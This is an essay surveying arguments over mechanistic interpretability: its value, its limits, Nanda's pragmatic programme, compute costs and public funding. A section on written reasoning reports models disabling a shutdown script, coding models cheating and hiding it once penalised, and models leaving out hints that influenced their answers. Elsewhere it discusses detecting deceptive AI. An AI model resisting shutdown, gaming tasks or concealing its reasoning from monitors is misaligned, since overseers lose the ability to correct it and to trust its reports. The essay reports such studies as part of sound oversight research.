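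Potts counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, which makes his claim easier to defend because all developers study their models' failures. It's less clear how much studying circuits in detail adds, and no one has publicly traced most of the efficiency gains in frontier models to a cause.

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known argument that scaling works better than insight. Computing gets cheaper every year. Programs with built-in human knowledge of chess, Go and speech recognition did well at first, but general methods that made better use of growing compute eventually outperformed them. Sutton concludes that researchers should work on search and learning, and stop looking for simple ways to think about what minds contain.

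Potts replies that understanding models doesn't have to mean building human knowledge into them. Early language models labelled each token with its absolute position in the text, which made long texts difficult for them to handle. Researchers studied how models represent position and developed methods that work on much longer texts. The new methods contain no rules of grammar, and they made scaling easier. Sutton's history is a good reason not to write expert knowledge into a model by hand, but it has little to do with studying a model after training.

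If understanding models helps people improve them, it may also make them dangerous sooner. Critics of interpretability often cite induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Researchers at Anthropic described them while trying to understand language models, and others then used the idea to design more efficient networks. Potts lists these networks among the field's successes, but someone who wants AI progress to slow down would consider them a drawback.

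Nobody has measured the overall effect, which probably depends on the kind of finding. A method for detecting deception does much less to improve capability than a better way to choose training settings. The concern therefore applies most to general theories of training and least to tools for auditing finished models. In a discussion of the DeepMind article, one reader went further and argued that open-ended curiosity had produced powerful AI.

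### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that research can achieve the goal of explaining how models decide. They argue that people can only use an explanation short enough to keep in mind, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, and much of that detail deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave out those cases, where many of the risks arise. They add that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, a much smaller model could probably do the same job.

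Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a series of disappointments. In 2020, researchers replaced layers of a network with random values and found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still gave nearly the same result. In 2021, another team found sentences that seemed to show what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from the field as roughly nonexistent. That goes too far even by their own account, since they praise methods that find and change directions in a model's internal activity, which many interpretability researchers would count as part of their field.

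Potts answers that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can measure far more in a neural network, and repeat far more experiments, than biologists can with living things. But biologists settle for partial explanations, and researchers who study neural networks might too.

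The two sides disagree less once it's clear what needs explaining. There is probably no short explanation of everything a model might do, but a single decision can have one. For example, Claude worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, but forecasts still depend on the physics of heat and fluids, which came from basic research. So their argument is mainly about the level at which to look for explanations.

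In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) still thinks full understanding is worth pursuing. He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own view. He compares testing models from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a little information, whereas a proper debugger can expose mistaken assumptions all at once. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

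Gao's evidence is the progress since the 2022 study of names in GPT-2. The attention heads in the circuit found in that study have about 1,660 channels in total. OpenAI's sparse models can do tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. As Gao says, the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be easy to explain.

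He also admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that he and his colleagues can devise. One reader questioned whether full understanding is possible even in principle, because being certain of any single answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

### The race between capability and understanding

Amodei describes a race between interpretability research and AI systems that are quickly becoming powerful but are poorly understood. He argues that it would be unacceptable to depend on such systems without knowing how they work, so the research has to speed up. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also hope that understanding a model's mechanisms could give more assurance about its behaviour, but they list many problems that researchers have to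 solve first.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the "interpretability gap", the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it, could widen. This seems likely, but nobody has a unit for understanding, so we can't compare its growth with that of model capabilities as we can compare the growth of compute with that of price-performance.

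Amodei's own dates also make it hard for interpretability to be ready in time. In April 2025 he expected very powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within 5 to 10 years. On those dates, the research would arrive three to nine years late. He suggests using export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could use to advance interpretability. But even a full two years would be less than the shortest delay of three years.

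Anthropic set an earlier goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it still wasn't clear whether current approaches were suitable for the most serious failures. Apart from doing more research, developers could respond to a gap in understanding by slowing down, or governments could keep poorly understood systems out of critical uses. Amodei has reasons to prefer a response that lets development continue, because his company is competing in this race and hopes to sell interpretability as a commercial advantage.

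### One imperfect check among several

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the most realistic way to find out whether an advanced AI was deceiving people. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. Critics of behavioural tests point out that a clever model could fool the tests, but they don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors and leave out much of the model, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they didn't miss it. Nanda suggests a 99.9 percent chance of preventing catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability, and doesn't expect human researchers to reach it with either interpretability or behavioural tests without a breakthrough.

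One reader suggested running only the part of the model people understand. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they described.

Nanda still thinks internal checks are worth having, because they may fail in different cases from behavioural tests. If tests miss 20 percent of deceptive models and an internal check misses half, only 10 percent get past both, provided the failures are independent. If every model that fools the tests also fools the internal check, the internal check adds nothing. Nobody has measured how independent the failures are for deceptive frontier models. Using both checks would also produce more false alarms.

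In July 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability research was probably dead. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously, but now saw a high chance that it would matter a moderate amount.

### The pragmatic programme

Nanda's team turned this view into a research programme, which Nanda presented in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* on December 1, 2025 (Nanda, 2025). Under this programme, researchers should begin with a goal that matters for safety, then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on current models that would show progress towards the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

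In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues to discover it. The task tests understanding directly, so the programme isn't limited to controlling models. Its aim is to check whether the researchers have learned something true, whereas applied interpretability aims for a practical result.

The programme leaves some room for basic research. A team can follow its curiosity for a fixed period, often two weeks, but then has to show that what it found helps with some task. Nanda's team accept that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and that strict time limits could prevent some of them. They think some researchers should take the risk of undirected work, but that too many already do because they enjoy it most. This is their impression, and they say it's hard to tell how many people are really trying to explain whole networks.

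One early critic replied that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of today's projects to fund, because for every such theory there were many that led nowhere.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, makes a more practical objection. Work that looks inside a model takes more resources than work that doesn't, yet under the programme both compete on the same measure. The projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. This could happen if funders looked only at scores. The hidden-goal task shows that researchers can choose a measure that rewards understanding, though such a measure is harder to design.

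By 2026 much of the debate was about standards. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field, though they say they don't want to discourage exploration. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues instead that the field has no general rules for getting from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism, and borrows principles from neuroscience to supply them. The field could have both problems. A finding can lead to a useful decision even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as happened with batch normalisation.

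### Reading the model's written reasoning

Reading the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers takes far less effort than tracing circuits, and a second model can do most of the reading. Nanda thinks a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down important steps, which would make them hard to hide.

His team tried this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model was supposed to finish a series of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion about priorities may not explain the behaviour in every model.

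OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of its cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when OpenAI trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. In another 2025 test, Anthropic added hints to questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in only about 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

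In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide for GPT-6 Astra, the model it began releasing that month. This is one company's assessment of one model, and different training might reverse the decline, but it is a reason not to treat written reasoning as a permanent substitute for basic research on how models decide. Some researchers also expect future models to do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that never become words.

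For now, reading a model's written reasoning is a sensible first step. The text alone can't show whether it reflects how the model decided, so researchers would need evidence from inside the model to check. Outsiders also depend on the developer for access to the full reasoning, since companies often show users only a summary.

### What the gap between scale and hardware changes

The gap between training compute and price-performance makes some kinds of interpretability research more expensive, but not all of them.

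Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its parameters. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, storing it in 16-bit numbers would have taken nine of Nvidia's 40-gigabyte A100 chips. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters but stores most of them in four bits each, and it fits on six B300s. The newer chips cost more each, but the number needed to hold a very large model hasn't grown. Activation patching mostly requires running the model repeatedly, so the compute it needs depends far more on the model's size than on how much compute was used to train it.

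If sparse autoencoders keep needing a constant share of the compute used to train the model being studied, the compute they need will grow about 3.4 times a year, as fast as training compute itself, and universities won't keep up for long. Outsiders can't use them on closed models, however much compute they have, because they can't examine the parameters.

The expense of large models would matter less if researchers could learn the same things from small ones, and sometimes they can. Anthropic found induction heads in models with only two layers and then saw signs of them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best training settings also carried over from small models to large ones. But smaller models lack some skills, such as Chinchilla's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Nanda's team warn that tiny models may have quirks that don't generalise, and ask for a better justification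 before anyone studies them. Gao thinks researchers would learn how to understand GPT-2 by fully understanding GPT-1. Researchers still have to check each finding on a larger model, but this takes far fewer resources than making every discovery there.

The gap also weakens Sutton's argument for the near future. He assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper, but most of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending. If compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times a year, algorithms account for 41 percent of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If spending levelled off and compute grew only as fast as price-performance, 1.49 times a year, algorithms would account for 73 percent. Knowing how to use compute well would then matter more. But studying circuits might not supply that knowledge, since most algorithmic progress has come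 from trial and error.

### What governments and funders have committed

Public commitments are small by the industry's standards, and few are specifically for basic research on models. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that people understand the inner workings of frontier systems poorly. It called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but set no budget. The National Science Foundation had already awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, though not for any particular line of research.

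Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and its partners. Contributions from OpenAI and others had raised this to £27 million by February 2026. The fund covers about a dozen fields, including interpretability. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research, with interpretability among many other topics.

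The British fund totals about $36 million, slightly less than the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run and about 7 percent of the estimate for Grok 4's. Amodei argues that academics can do much of this research without enormous computing resources, and he mostly asks governments for rules. He wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but he opposes requiring such tests for now because it isn't clear what a law should require.
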